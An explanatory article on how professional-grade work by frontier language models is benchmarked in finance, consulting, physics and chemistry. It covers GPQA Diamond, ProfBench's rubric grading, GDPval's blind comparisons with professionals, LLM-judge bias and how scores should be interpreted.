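# Can frontier language models do professional work in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry? The tests and what they show

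## What counts as professional-grade work, and how it is tested

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write replies to requests. With suitable software, they can also read files, run code and build spreadsheets. Frontier models are the most capable ones available at a given date. Banks, consulting firms and laboratories want to know whether these models can do work for which they now pay bankers, consultants, physicists and chemists. Such work usually ends in a deliverable, the finished product that a client or manager receives, such as a valuation memo, a slide deck, or an analysis of measurements with the code behind it. Developers and outside testers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, to try to measure whether models can do this work.

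The best-known benchmarks in these fields look like university exams, and frontier models now make few mistakes on them. By October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had answered 96.3% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, according to the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* results page from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Another test, GDP.pdf, has 100 tasks in which a model must answer a professional's question from long documents full of tables, footnotes and exclusions. In results published in September, Astra met every requirement 33.2% of the time, the best result of any model at that date (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Part of the gap comes from GDP.pdf's stricter marking, since one missed requirement fails the whole task. Even so, a near-perfect exam score does not show that a model can write a professional report or finish an analysis.

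### The exams

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA ("graduate-level Google-proof Q&A") in November 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Skilled people from other fields spent over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access and got 34% right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65%. Diamond is a subset of 198 questions. Vals AI, another tester, says on its *GPQA Diamond* results page that the subset keeps only questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts did.

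In one sample question, the solver must choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell apart two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The energy of a short-lived state is uncertain by roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the lifetime, which is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state here. Only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger than that. The solver has to know this principle and apply it, and the question provides all the other information needed.

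GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the test came out, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported Diamond scores of 50.6% for GPT-4o and 77.3% for o1, a model the company had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The gain was uneven across subjects, with o1 reaching 92.8% in physics but 64.7% in chemistry. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 92.4%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 for science and math*, and Astra scored 96.3% within a year of that. Testers use different prompts and settings, which can move a score by a few points (Vals AI measured o1 at 73.2%), but the overall rise is far larger.

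Diamond is saturated, meaning that top scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between models. On Vals AI's September 2026 list, 26 models score above 90%, and most of them are only a handful of questions apart, since each question is worth half a percentage point. Vals AI has stopped running Diamond on new models, and Artificial Analysis dropped it from its main index in September 2026.

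Two human-expert baselines are in use, and they cover different sets of questions. The 65% comes from Rein and colleagues' validators and refers to the full question set. It rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes that the experts later recognised. Those validators cannot supply a fair baseline for Diamond, which by design contains only questions they got right. In 2024 OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and they scored just under 70%. Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* quotes that figure from a news report in *Nature*, and OpenAI's later publications give it as 70%. Artificial Analysis prints the 65% next to Diamond, although it belongs to the larger set. o1 had already passed all of these figures, so the choice of baseline no longer affects whether it outscored the experts. OpenAI concluded that o1 was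 better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve, but not that it was more capable than a PhD in all respects.

MMLU-Pro is broader, with 12,000 questions in 14 subjects that include business and law as well as the sciences. It replaced an older test, MMLU, on which the leading models had similar scores. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) describes two main changes. Questions have ten answer options instead of four, which cuts the expected score from guessing to 10%, and more of them are hard college-level problems. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo grew from one point on MMLU to nine on MMLU-Pro, but the new test has since stopped separating the leading models well. Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a tracker of benchmark results, puts the top models of 2026 at about 91% on MMLU-Pro, and VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the index dropped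 the test in its January 2026 revision.

Phan, Gatti, Han and colleagues (2025) meant *Humanity's Last Exam* to get ahead of this cycle by being the final closed-ended academic benchmark with broad subject coverage. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. Scale AI notes that about a quarter of the questions are multiple choice and 14% require reading a diagram or figure. The questions that aren't multiple choice have short, known answers. At launch, models got fewer than 10% right, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results*. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 55.5% on the 2,158 text-only questions, the top score in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. Some of the official chemistry answers are wrong, so a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%. Artificial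 Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now lists the original as a legacy test beside HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions whose scores are not comparable with the old ones.

### What an exam question leaves out

Whoever writes a question of this kind does much of the work in advance by selecting the relevant facts, deciding what the solver should find and making sure that exactly one answer is right. For example, GPQA Diamond excludes questions on which the experts disagreed.

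An analyst at a bank or consulting firm starts from something like a shared folder. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AA-Briefcase, a test that imitates this situation. Each project spans several weeks and comes with thousands of source files, including chat exports, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and board papers. The model has to find the relevant information, record the assumptions it made where the request was unclear, and hand in files that other people can open and edit.

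Exams also set the method in advance. R&D World describes an experiment in which AI agents (models that use tools over many steps) had six days and budgets of $3,000 to do their own research. They reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers capably enough. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and their papers received scores of "reject" and "strong reject".

A multiple-choice score also doesn't show whether a model can tell when it is wrong. A lucky guess earns the same mark as a sound derivation, and a confident error scores no lower than a blank. In paid work a confident error is usually worse than no answer, because the client may act on it. The tax test in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* is closer to paid work, since agents must go through a client's records and notice problems that the client may have overlooked. In late 2026 the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, cleared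 the 95% pass mark in 10.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 4.8%.

OpenAI's FrontierScience, from December 2025, includes both short-answer problems and open-ended research tasks. One part has 100 short-answer problems written by former medallists of the international science olympiads. The other has 60 research subtasks written by PhD-level scientists, each marked out of ten, with seven points needed for an answer to count as correct. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad problems and 25% on the research subtasks. The gap can't be attributed to open-endedness alone, because the two parts also differ in difficulty and pass mark. The research subtasks also leave out much of a scientist's job, since they involve no folder to search and no experiment to run.

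### Three ways to grade

When a task has no single right answer, someone has to decide what makes an answer good. A hypothetical valuation task shows the ways to do this.

| Method | Task | What the grader does |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable final answer | A business will earn $10 million a year forever. What is it worth at a discount rate of 8%? | Accepts $125 million and nothing else. |
| Comparison with a professional's deliverable | Write the client a two-page memo on what the business is worth. | Reads the model's memo and a banker's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. |
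| Rubric | Write the same memo. | Goes down a list: uses the 8% rate; arrives at $125 million; warns that one customer provides half the earnings. |

A checkable answer leaves little room for dispute and is easy to mark. It need not be a number. In Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research workflow tasks, a model works at a command line and passes a task only if its results pass every automatic test. But requiring checkable answers limits what a tester can ask. OpenAI says of its olympiad problems that easy verification often comes at the expense of open-endedness. A correct answer of $125 million may rest on faulty reasoning, and checking the figure doesn't show whether the memo around it would mislead the client.

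An expert who compares a model's memo with a banker's judges each as a whole, including qualities that nobody thought to write down, and the banker's memo supplies a human standard. Testers usually report a win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders rate the model's work as good as or better than the professional's. But expert time is expensive and tastes differ. A preference also doesn't show what was wrong with the losing memo, or whether either was fit to send. Some testers compare models only with each other and compute Elo ratings, the kind of relative scores used in chess. Artificial Analysis does this with tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations, and fixes the scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. These ratings rank the models but don't show how any of them compares with a competent human.

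A rubric is a list of criteria that an expert writes for one task. It allows partial credit and shows where an answer fell short. One chemistry subtask in FrontierScience asks about chemical changes to a family of dyes. An answer earns a full point for explaining what certain shifts in the dyes' magnetic resonance spectra reveal about their electrons, and half a point for only identifying the pattern. But a rubric covers only what the expert foresaw, so an answer can meet every criterion and still contain an invented fact. Artificial Analysis and the legal-software company Harvey guard against this in their test of legal work by checking each document against the source files and giving no credit to one with a material fabrication, even if it meets the whole rubric. OpenAI also concedes that grading long tasks by rubric is less objective than checking a final answer.

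GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria, and Artificial Analysis runs each model on every task five times, so grading one model takes 6,375 separate judgments. Many testers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. OpenAI considered human experts the ideal graders for FrontierScience, but found that this would not scale, so it wrote rubrics that GPT-5 could apply. Even short answers often need an LLM judge, because a simple text match would reject "0.125 billion dollars" if the reference answer were "$125 million". Artificial Analysis uses an LLM judge to grade Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

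LLM judges also make errors. They may favour work from their own model family, so Artificial Analysis splits the grading of AA-Briefcase among judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce that bias. Judges can also miss errors because they lack information. The GDP.pdf judge receives the task, the answer and one criterion, but not the source document, so it cannot catch a misquoted figure that the criterion does not mention. Scores can also change with the judge. Surge AI, which created GDP.pdf, uses a different judge and feeds in the documents differently, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing its results directly with Surge AI's.

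### From verdicts to a score

Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. Testers often estimate it more precisely by running each task several times and averaging over all the attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts, and Pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. If a model attempts each of 100 tasks five times and solves 40 every time, 30 only sometimes and 30 never, its Pass@5 is 70%, its Pass^5 is 40%, and its Pass@1 is in between. Pass@k overstates how useful a model is unless someone can identify the successful attempt, which may take an expert if the task is a client memo. Pass^k is closer to what an employer means by reliability, and Artificial Analysis uses Pass^5 for a test of spreadsheet and document analysis.

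Rubric criteria can be combined into a score in different ways. The mean score is the average share of criteria that an answer meets. All-pass gives credit only if the answer meets every criterion, so a memo that meets nine out of ten counts as 90% in the mean score and zero in the all-pass rate. Artificial Analysis reports both for GDP.pdf and uses all-pass as the headline figure. FrontierScience and DAYJOB take a middle course, with pass marks of 70% and 95% respectively. How harsh all-pass is depends on which criterion the memo missed. A reviewer can fix a missing citation in a minute, while a wrong discount rate ruins the valuation, but both metrics treat the two errors alike unless the rubric weights them differently.

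## ProfBench: reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting graded by rubric

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tests language models in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting with a single method. The model receives a request like one a professional might give a junior colleague, along with supporting documents, and writes a report. An LLM judge then checks the report against a rubric. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, GPT-5 led with 65.9%. Wang and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also develops language models, presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

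### Writing the tasks and rubrics

ProfBench has 80 tasks, 20 in each field. Thirty-eight professionals from eight countries wrote them. Each wrote at most five and spent 10 to 20 hours on each task. The scientists generally had PhDs from one of the world's top 100 universities. The consultants generally had at least two years at a large firm such as McKinsey or Deloitte, or four years at another firm, and the finance writers had at least two years at a selective bank. NVIDIA calls the business tasks "Finance MBA" and "Consulting MBA", but judging by its percentages, only about seven of the 38 writers had an MBA. Most of the other business writers had a bachelor's degree in a related subject.

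Wang and colleagues asked for tasks that would be difficult for the best models of July 2025, and they barred the task writers from using language models at any stage. The writers also wrote the rubrics, which have 15 to 60 criteria per task, about 31 on average. They rated the importance of each criterion and gave a reason for including it. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some point. In the final set, 63% of the criteria concern reasoning, 34% concern extracting the right facts, and 3% concern style.

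Each writer then graded three reports by OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 on their own task, answering yes or no for every criterion. With about 2,450 criteria across all tasks and three reports per task, this produced 7,347 verdicts. To check them, two more experts in the same field regraded 1,127 of them. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.912. The experts therefore rarely disagreed about whether a report met a given criterion. Kappa doesn't measure whether they would agree on which criteria belong in the rubric.

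NVIDIA keeps half the tasks private to limit contamination. The scores in the paper come from the 40 public tasks on NVIDIA's *ProfBench* code page, so each field's score depends on only about ten tasks.

The writers also picked supporting documents from the public internet. The originals averaged 142 pages per task, and the longest document had 838. Many models in 2025 could not take in that much text, so the writers kept only the most relevant parts, about 25 pages per task. In a bank or consulting firm, finding those pages would be part of the assignment, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the cuts made the tasks substantially easier.

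### A memo on vaccine bonds, and two science problems

One finance task comes from a team at an investment bank that is considering a new unit for health, social and environmental finance. The team wants to study the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), which sells bonds to fund Gavi, the vaccine alliance. IFFIm repays the investors with money from donor governments' long-term pledges.

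The model has to write an investment memo explaining how IFFIm raised its money and how it used securitisation, which turns future payments into something investors can buy today. The memo should summarise past bond issues and their buyers, set out the risks, and judge whether IFFIm has succeeded. It should also consider whether the same approach could work elsewhere and, if so, propose three to five candidates. The team wants mostly prose, with the reasoning explained.

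Three of the published criteria show how much the items in one rubric can vary:

- The memo states that breaching IFFIm's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating.
- The memo states that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments.
- The memo notes that copying the IFFIm model requires strong donor support, a robust risk framework and proven impact.

The liquidity criterion reasonably tests whether the model identified a risk that matters to a bond investor. A model could meet the vaccine criterion from general knowledge, and a memo that didn't meet it might serve the bank just as well. The last criterion rewards a conclusion that the task's writer reached, so a memo that made a good case for different conditions would lose the points.

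The published science examples look more like long exam problems than reports. In the chemistry example, a model calculates volumes, concentrations and acidity at three points as sodium hydroxide neutralises a mixture of acetic and formic acid. One criterion accepts 0.11938 litres, give or take 0.001, as the volume needed to reach pH 7. Neutralising both acids completely takes 0.12 litres, which falls inside that range, so a model that confused the two points would still pass this criterion, though other criteria might catch the mistake.

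The physics example adds five heavy particles to the Standard Model of particle physics and asks for the ratio of two coefficients. It has a single final answer, 232/195, but the rubric gives credit for intermediate steps, such as the correct sum for one of the coefficients (65/4).

### From criteria to a score

Each criterion is worth 4 points if it is critical, 3 if major, 2 if minor and 1 if additional. A report's score is the points it earns divided by the points available.

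Suppose a rubric has one critical, two major, one minor and one additional criterion, for 13 points. A report that meets only the critical criterion, one major criterion and the minor one earns 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 points, or 69%. An unweighted mean would give it 60% for meeting three of the five criteria, and an all-pass rule would give it zero.

If another report fails only the critical criterion, it earns 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 points and also scores 69%. A critical failure lowers the score more than a minor one, but it doesn't disqualify the report. A full ProfBench rubric has about 31 criteria with an average weight of 2.9, so failing one critical criterion lowers the score by only four to five percentage points. A memo could contain an error that a bank would consider fatal and still score above 90%.

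### Choosing the judge

Wang and colleagues tested more than 40 models as judges before grading any new reports. A judge receives a report and one criterion, and answers yes or no. Like the GDP.pdf judge, it doesn't receive the source documents, and it doesn't receive the request either.

ProfBench measures a judge's agreement with the human graders by Macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for "yes" verdicts and one for "no" verdicts. The F1 for "yes" combines the share of the judge's yeses that the human also gave with the share of the human's yeses that the judge also gave, and it is low if either share is low. The F1 for "no" is calculated the same way. The human graders said yes to a little less than half the criteria, so a judge that always said yes would be right almost half the time but would have a Macro-F1 of only about 32 out of 100.

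Agreement is not enough, because LLM judges tend to favour their own model family, which is known as self-preference or self-enhancement bias. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier test, DeepResearch Bench, as an example. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both the criteria and the reference answers for that test, then received more than 97% of the available marks on every dimension.

ProfBench measures a judge's bias by taking the share of criteria that the judge passed for each of the three report-writing models and subtracting the share that humans passed. A positive result means the judge was too lenient towards that model. The bias index is the highest result minus the lowest, so a judge that is equally lenient towards all three models has an index of zero. A judge's overall score is its Macro-F1 minus its bias index.

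| Judge | Macro-F1 | Leniency to o3 | Leniency to R1 | Leniency to Grok 4 | Bias index | Overall | Cost of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, mixed effort | 78.7 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 78.2 | $0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2 | +3.1 | +2.8 | +2.1 | 1.0 | 78.2 | $41.46 |
| Grok 4 | 77.7 | +0.7 | +2.5 | +1.8 | 1.8 | 75.9 | $58.70 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 77.0 | −0.5 | −5.6 | −5.0 | 5.1 | 71.9 | $7.29 |
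| GPT-4.1-nano | 67.9 | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 | 54.1 | $0.56 |

The bias index measures uneven grading from any cause, and self-preference is only one possibility. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 graded o3, another OpenAI model, about five points more leniently than its rivals, which is consistent with self-preference. But GPT-4.1-nano, also from OpenAI, graded o3 much more harshly than the others, and Grok 4 graded R1 most leniently.

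NVIDIA chose gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with freely downloadable weights, as the judge. It tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro at less than 2% of the cost. Wang and colleagues found that it judged physics, chemistry and style better when it reasoned at length, and the rest better when it reasoned briefly, so they set the reasoning effort separately for each group. They chose this combination after seeing results on the same data, so 78.2 may be slightly too high.

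The check on bias is also incomplete, because the only OpenAI reports with human grades were o3's. GPT-5, which comes from OpenAI, as does the judge, topped the ranking, 5.6 points ahead of the best Google model. The judge would have to favour GPT-5 far more than it favoured o3 to account for that lead, which is possible but unlikely.

The judge's overall scores were close to those based on human verdicts, because its mistakes on individual criteria mostly cancelled out. R1 scored 46.8% under the judge and 46.1% under the human verdicts, Grok 4 scored 50.5% and 51.8%, and o3 scored 53.5% and 52.7%.

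The judge's errors might not cancel out so neatly within a field. Its Macro-F1 was 89.5 in physics, 79.7 in consulting, 72.2 in finance and 68.9 in chemistry. The low chemistry score is not particular to gpt-oss-120b, since no judge scored much above 70 there. Very roughly, a Macro-F1 of 69 means the judge disagrees with the human on three criteria out of ten.

Errors at that rate would narrow the gaps between chemistry scores. Suppose the judge reverses 30% of its verdicts at random. A report that meets 80% of the criteria would then score 62%, and one that meets 60% would score 54%, so a difference of 20 points would shrink to eight. Even a perfect report would get only 70%. Some real chemistry scores are higher than that, so the judge's errors must be less evenly spread. Wang and colleagues measured leniency only over all four fields together, so the chemistry scores could also be too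 high or too low as a group. Small differences between models in chemistry therefore mean little. Physics scores reflect expert verdicts much more closely.

### What the models of 2025 scored

Each model wrote 16 reports on every public task, and the published scores are averages. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored highest of these models, with 65.9%. o3 got 61.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini each got 60.3%, Claude Sonnet 4 got 55.8%, and Grok 4 got 53.4%. GPT-5 scored 87.0% on GPQA Diamond, so it had much more room to improve on ProfBench, although the two percentages measure different things.

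GPT-5's overall score varied by about one point between runs, but scores on a single task could vary far more. On one chemistry task, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 16 attempts scored from 11% to 64%.

Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high increased its overall score from 61.1% to 65.9% and more than tripled the cost of the run. Most of the gain came from chemistry, which rose by 14 points, while consulting rose by five and finance by less than three. Surprisingly, longer reasoning didn't help with physics derivations. The physics score fell by two points, which is within the normal variation between runs.

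Answer length may partly explain this. When Wang and colleagues set GPT-5 to write more briefly, its reports became 31% shorter and its overall score fell by three points. Its physics score fell by seven points, from 49.9% to 42.9%, while its consulting score did not fall. Physics rubrics often credit intermediate steps. In the particle problem, for example, one criterion requires the report to calculate the weight of the fifth particle from its two charges. A model could do this correctly in its private reasoning, leave it out of the report and lose the points. GPT-5 wrote longer reports when set to minimal reasoning, which may have helped it keep up in physics.

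Longer reports did not always score higher. Letting GPT-5 write 32% more added only 1.1 points to its score. The non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the longest reports, at about 24,000 characters, and scored 46.6%, while o3 scored 61.4% with about 4,200. But very short reports did badly. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged fewer than 1,800 characters and scored 27.6%.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best proprietary ones by 11 points overall. In physics, the best open-weight model was less than one point behind GPT-5, but the gap was about nine points in chemistry, ten in consulting and 15 in finance. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers of open models focused on mathematics and coding tests, which resemble physics, and paid less attention to the other fields.

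How the models received the documents may explain some of the finance gap. NVIDIA used the built-in PDF readers of OpenAI's and Google's proprietary models, but sent other models' documents through the default converter of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Those other models included two proprietary ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. They scored 50.8% and 44.3% in finance, much closer to the best open-weight model's 48.8% than to GPT-5's 63.7%. Documents also mattered most in finance, where giving them to o3 raised its score by 17.5 points, compared with about six in physics.

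### Scores from 2026

Newer scores come from a different version of the test. In December 2025 NVIDIA said that outsiders could not run the original version because the company could not release the documents. The main leaderboard now uses the prompt alone, with 160 reports per model instead of 640.

Wang and colleagues had already measured how much the documents helped. On the same tasks, o3 scored 52.0% with only the prompt, 56.1% with web search and 61.4% with the selected documents. Web search closed less than half of the 9.4-point gap, although it gave the model about 13 times as much text as the selected documents did. Most of the loss was on factual criteria, where o3's score fell from 60.4% to 43.3% without documents.

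Without the documents, models often asked for missing figures, such as a property company's income and debts. A good analyst would do the same, but such a reply meets few of the rubric's criteria. In the prompt-only version, a model that remembers the figures or guesses them correctly therefore scores higher than one that asks for them.

On 17 June 2026, the top score on NVIDIA's *ProfBench* leaderboard was 61.3%, achieved without the documents. That is a gain of nine points in about a year over o3's prompt-only result. Scores rose by 20 points in chemistry, about ten in finance, five in consulting and three in physics. GPT-5 scored 65.9% with the documents. If they helped GPT-5 as much as they helped o3, it would have scored about 56% without them, so the 2026 model's lead over GPT-5 is probably around five points. Some of that lead may come from training on the test, since anyone could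 download the public tasks and their rubrics from late 2025.

### Is consulting easier than physics?

GPT-5 scored 80% in consulting and 49% in physics. The scores show a pattern across fields, but they don't support the conclusion that language models are close to replacing consultants and a long way from replacing physicists.

| Reports and conditions | Physics | Finance | Chemistry | Consulting |
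|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, Grok 4 and R1 on average, human-graded, with full documents and web search, unweighted (2025) | 40.3% | 39.1% | 59.4% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5, LLM-graded, with shortened documents (2025) | 49.3% | 63.7% | 70.6% | 80.0% |
| o3, LLM-graded, prompt only (2025) | 39.9% | 43.4% | 55.4% | 69.2% |
| Top score on the leaderboard, LLM-graded, prompt only (June 2026) | 42.9% | 52.9% | 75.5% | 73.9% |

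Physics and finance score lowest in every row, and chemistry and consulting highest, though the order within each pair changes. When humans graded the reports, finance came last and chemistry first. The human grades cover all 80 tasks and the other rows only the public half, so part of the difference may come from which tasks each row includes. The public half has only about ten tasks per field, so a few unusual ones can change a field's average a lot. If task scores in a field typically differ from the average by 20 points, that average has a margin of error of about ±12 points.

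The criteria also depend on one another more in some tasks than in others. A published consulting task asks for advice on an education company's entry into Hong Kong. The model must classify each competitor's teaching style, keep one part of the answer within 100 words, and work out hourly revenue from prices and discounts in the prompt. Many of these criteria are independent, so a model can misclassify one competitor and still get the others right. In the particle-physics problem, a wrong weight for one particle makes both the sum and the final ratio wrong, so one early error can fail several criteria and lower the score much more than a single error in the consulting report.

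The way NVIDIA collected the tasks limits the comparison further. It asked professionals for tasks that would be hard for models, rather than sampling the work that professionals ordinarily do, and the physicists may simply have been better at finding hard tasks. Every task is also a written request with a written answer, so a consulting score of 80% doesn't measure how well a model can interview a client's staff or persuade its board.

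ProfBench also has no human score for comparison. Professionals wrote the criteria and graded the models' reports, but none wrote reports under the same conditions for others to grade. A good consultant might score 95% on a colleague's rubric, which would put GPT-5's 80% well short of professional work. But the consultant might score only 70% because the colleague had listed points the consultant considered unimportant, and GPT-5's score would then be above the professional level.

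## GDPval: experts compare a model's deliverable with a professional's

OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, compares models with professionals, which ProfBench does not. Graders read a model's deliverable and a professional's for the same task and say which is better. The name refers to gross domestic product, because OpenAI picked the occupations by their weight in the US economy. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) reports that the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026 the best rate had reached 84.9%.

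### How OpenAI chose the occupations

OpenAI chose occupations from the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. In each sector, it looked for the five mainly digital occupations that earned the most in total wages. GPT-4o labelled each occupation's tasks, taken from the US Department of Labor's O\*NET database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on tasks that are frequent, important and relevant to the job. Retail trade supplied only four occupations, so the total is 44. People in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

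Ranking by total wages favours large occupations. In professional services, project management specialists ranked fifth, with combined earnings of $109 billion. A small profession such as physics can't reach that total, however well it pays. The full list in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) has no physicists, chemists or management consultants, so finance is the only one of the four fields that GDPval covers. The test does include mechanical engineers and project managers, but a model's results on their tasks are weak evidence of how it would do in physics research or strategy consulting.

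The finance part of GDPval is only partly about banking. Its five occupations are financial managers, financial and investment analysts, personal financial advisers, sales agents for securities and other financial services, and customer service representatives. Of these, the analysts do the work closest to an investment banker's. GDPval lists accountants and auditors under professional services.

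### Turning past work into tasks

The task writers had at least four years of experience in their occupation and 14 on average. OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten, and some of those accepted had previously worked at Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase or Morgan Stanley. Each expert wrote a request based on the kind of work they had done in their job, usually with reference files, and supplied a finished deliverable. Other experts then reviewed each task an average of five times, and the writers revised it between reviews.

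This produced 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in all. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for five tasks per occupation, 220 in total, and the 2025 results come from this public set. *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (The Decoder, 2025) describes one task, in which a mechanical engineer designs a test bench for a cable-winding system and submits a 3D model and a slide presentation. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) describes another, an audit concerned with financial crime. By the experts' estimates, which reviewers checked, the median public task takes a professional five hours and the longest takes 100.

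The requests are unusually complete. Experts rated 89% of them as well specified. A model gets one attempt and can't ask the client questions. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* also notes that the model doesn't have to search through a messy set of files. To test how much the detailed instructions help, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints such as where to find a figure in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the short versions, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Junior analysts often have to work out such context themselves, so the main scores probably overstate how well the models could replace them.

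### Blind grading

A grader from the relevant occupation receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranks the deliverables. The expert who wrote the task also produced the professional's deliverable. In the 2025 study, each model attempted every public task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

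The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change the writing style, so some graders may have recognised OpenAI models' frequent em dashes or Claude's regular use of the first person. Grok's name occasionally appeared in its deliverables.

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a preference and a tie count as half agreement. Human graders averaged 71% agreement, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. One expert's verdict is therefore weak evidence about one deliverable, although an average over hundreds of comparisons is much steadier. ProfBench's experts agreed far more closely, but they were answering narrower questions, such as whether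 a memo mentions a particular risk, which are easier to agree on than which of two memos is better overall.

OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points below the experts' agreement with one another. It did worse on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which is consistent with the self-preference that other LLM judges show, and it could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. OpenAI recommends using human experts for the actual results.

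A model that is level with professionals can have a win-or-tie rate above 50%, because the rate includes ties. If graders prefer the model in 40 comparisons out of 100, prefer the professional in 40 and call 20 ties, the two are level, but the model's win-or-tie rate is 60%. With more ties, the rate at which the two are level would be higher. Epoch AI notes that the public GDPval leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties, so a quoted "GDPval score" could be either.

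### From 12% to 85%

| Model | GDPval result | When reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | September 2025 |
| o3 | 35.2% | September 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | September 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | September 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 74% | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | April 2026 |

The first three figures come from the paper's cost analysis, where they are labelled only "win rates". GPT-4o came out in spring 2024, so the best result took about two years to rise from one comparison in eight to more than five in six.

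OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) also lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. GPT-5.5 Pro, the more expensive version, scored 82.3%, slightly below the standard model's 84.9%. If OpenAI used the 220 public tasks, a rate near 85% has a margin of error of up to five points, so the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. The table of professional benchmarks on OpenAI's September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not include GDPval, so 84.9% is still the latest figure in OpenAI's launch announcements.

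The announcement gives only the combined rate of wins and ties. Graders preferred GPT-5.5's work or called a tie in 84.9% of comparisons, and preferred the professional's in the other 15.1%. If the two were level, GPT-5.5 would also have won 15.1%, and about 70% would have been ties. Ties that common are unlikely, so GPT-5.5 probably won more often than it lost. By spring 2026, frontier models had passed the average professional in the test on tasks of this kind, with full instructions and one attempt.

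The evidence for finance is thinner. Patwardhan and colleagues found that every model had low win rates in some sectors. They name government, retail trade and wholesale trade, but not finance, as examples of sectors where the strongest models came close to parity with professionals. The public set also has only 25 finance tasks, five for each of five occupations. A finance win rate near 50% would have a margin of error of up to 20 points, and a rate for financial and investment analysts alone, based on five tasks, could be off by more than 40.

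OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.5 scored 88.5% on the company's internal investment-banking modelling tasks, but it doesn't describe the tasks or how it graded them. The score suggests that GPT-5.5 can do much of this modelling, but it doesn't show how the model compares with bankers.

### Layout, missing files and dangerous mistakes

In 2025 a model's win rate depended heavily on the type of file it had to produce. Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text, 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint presentations. GPT-5 had 22% on plain text and 36% on Excel files. The Decoder read these rates off one of the paper's charts.

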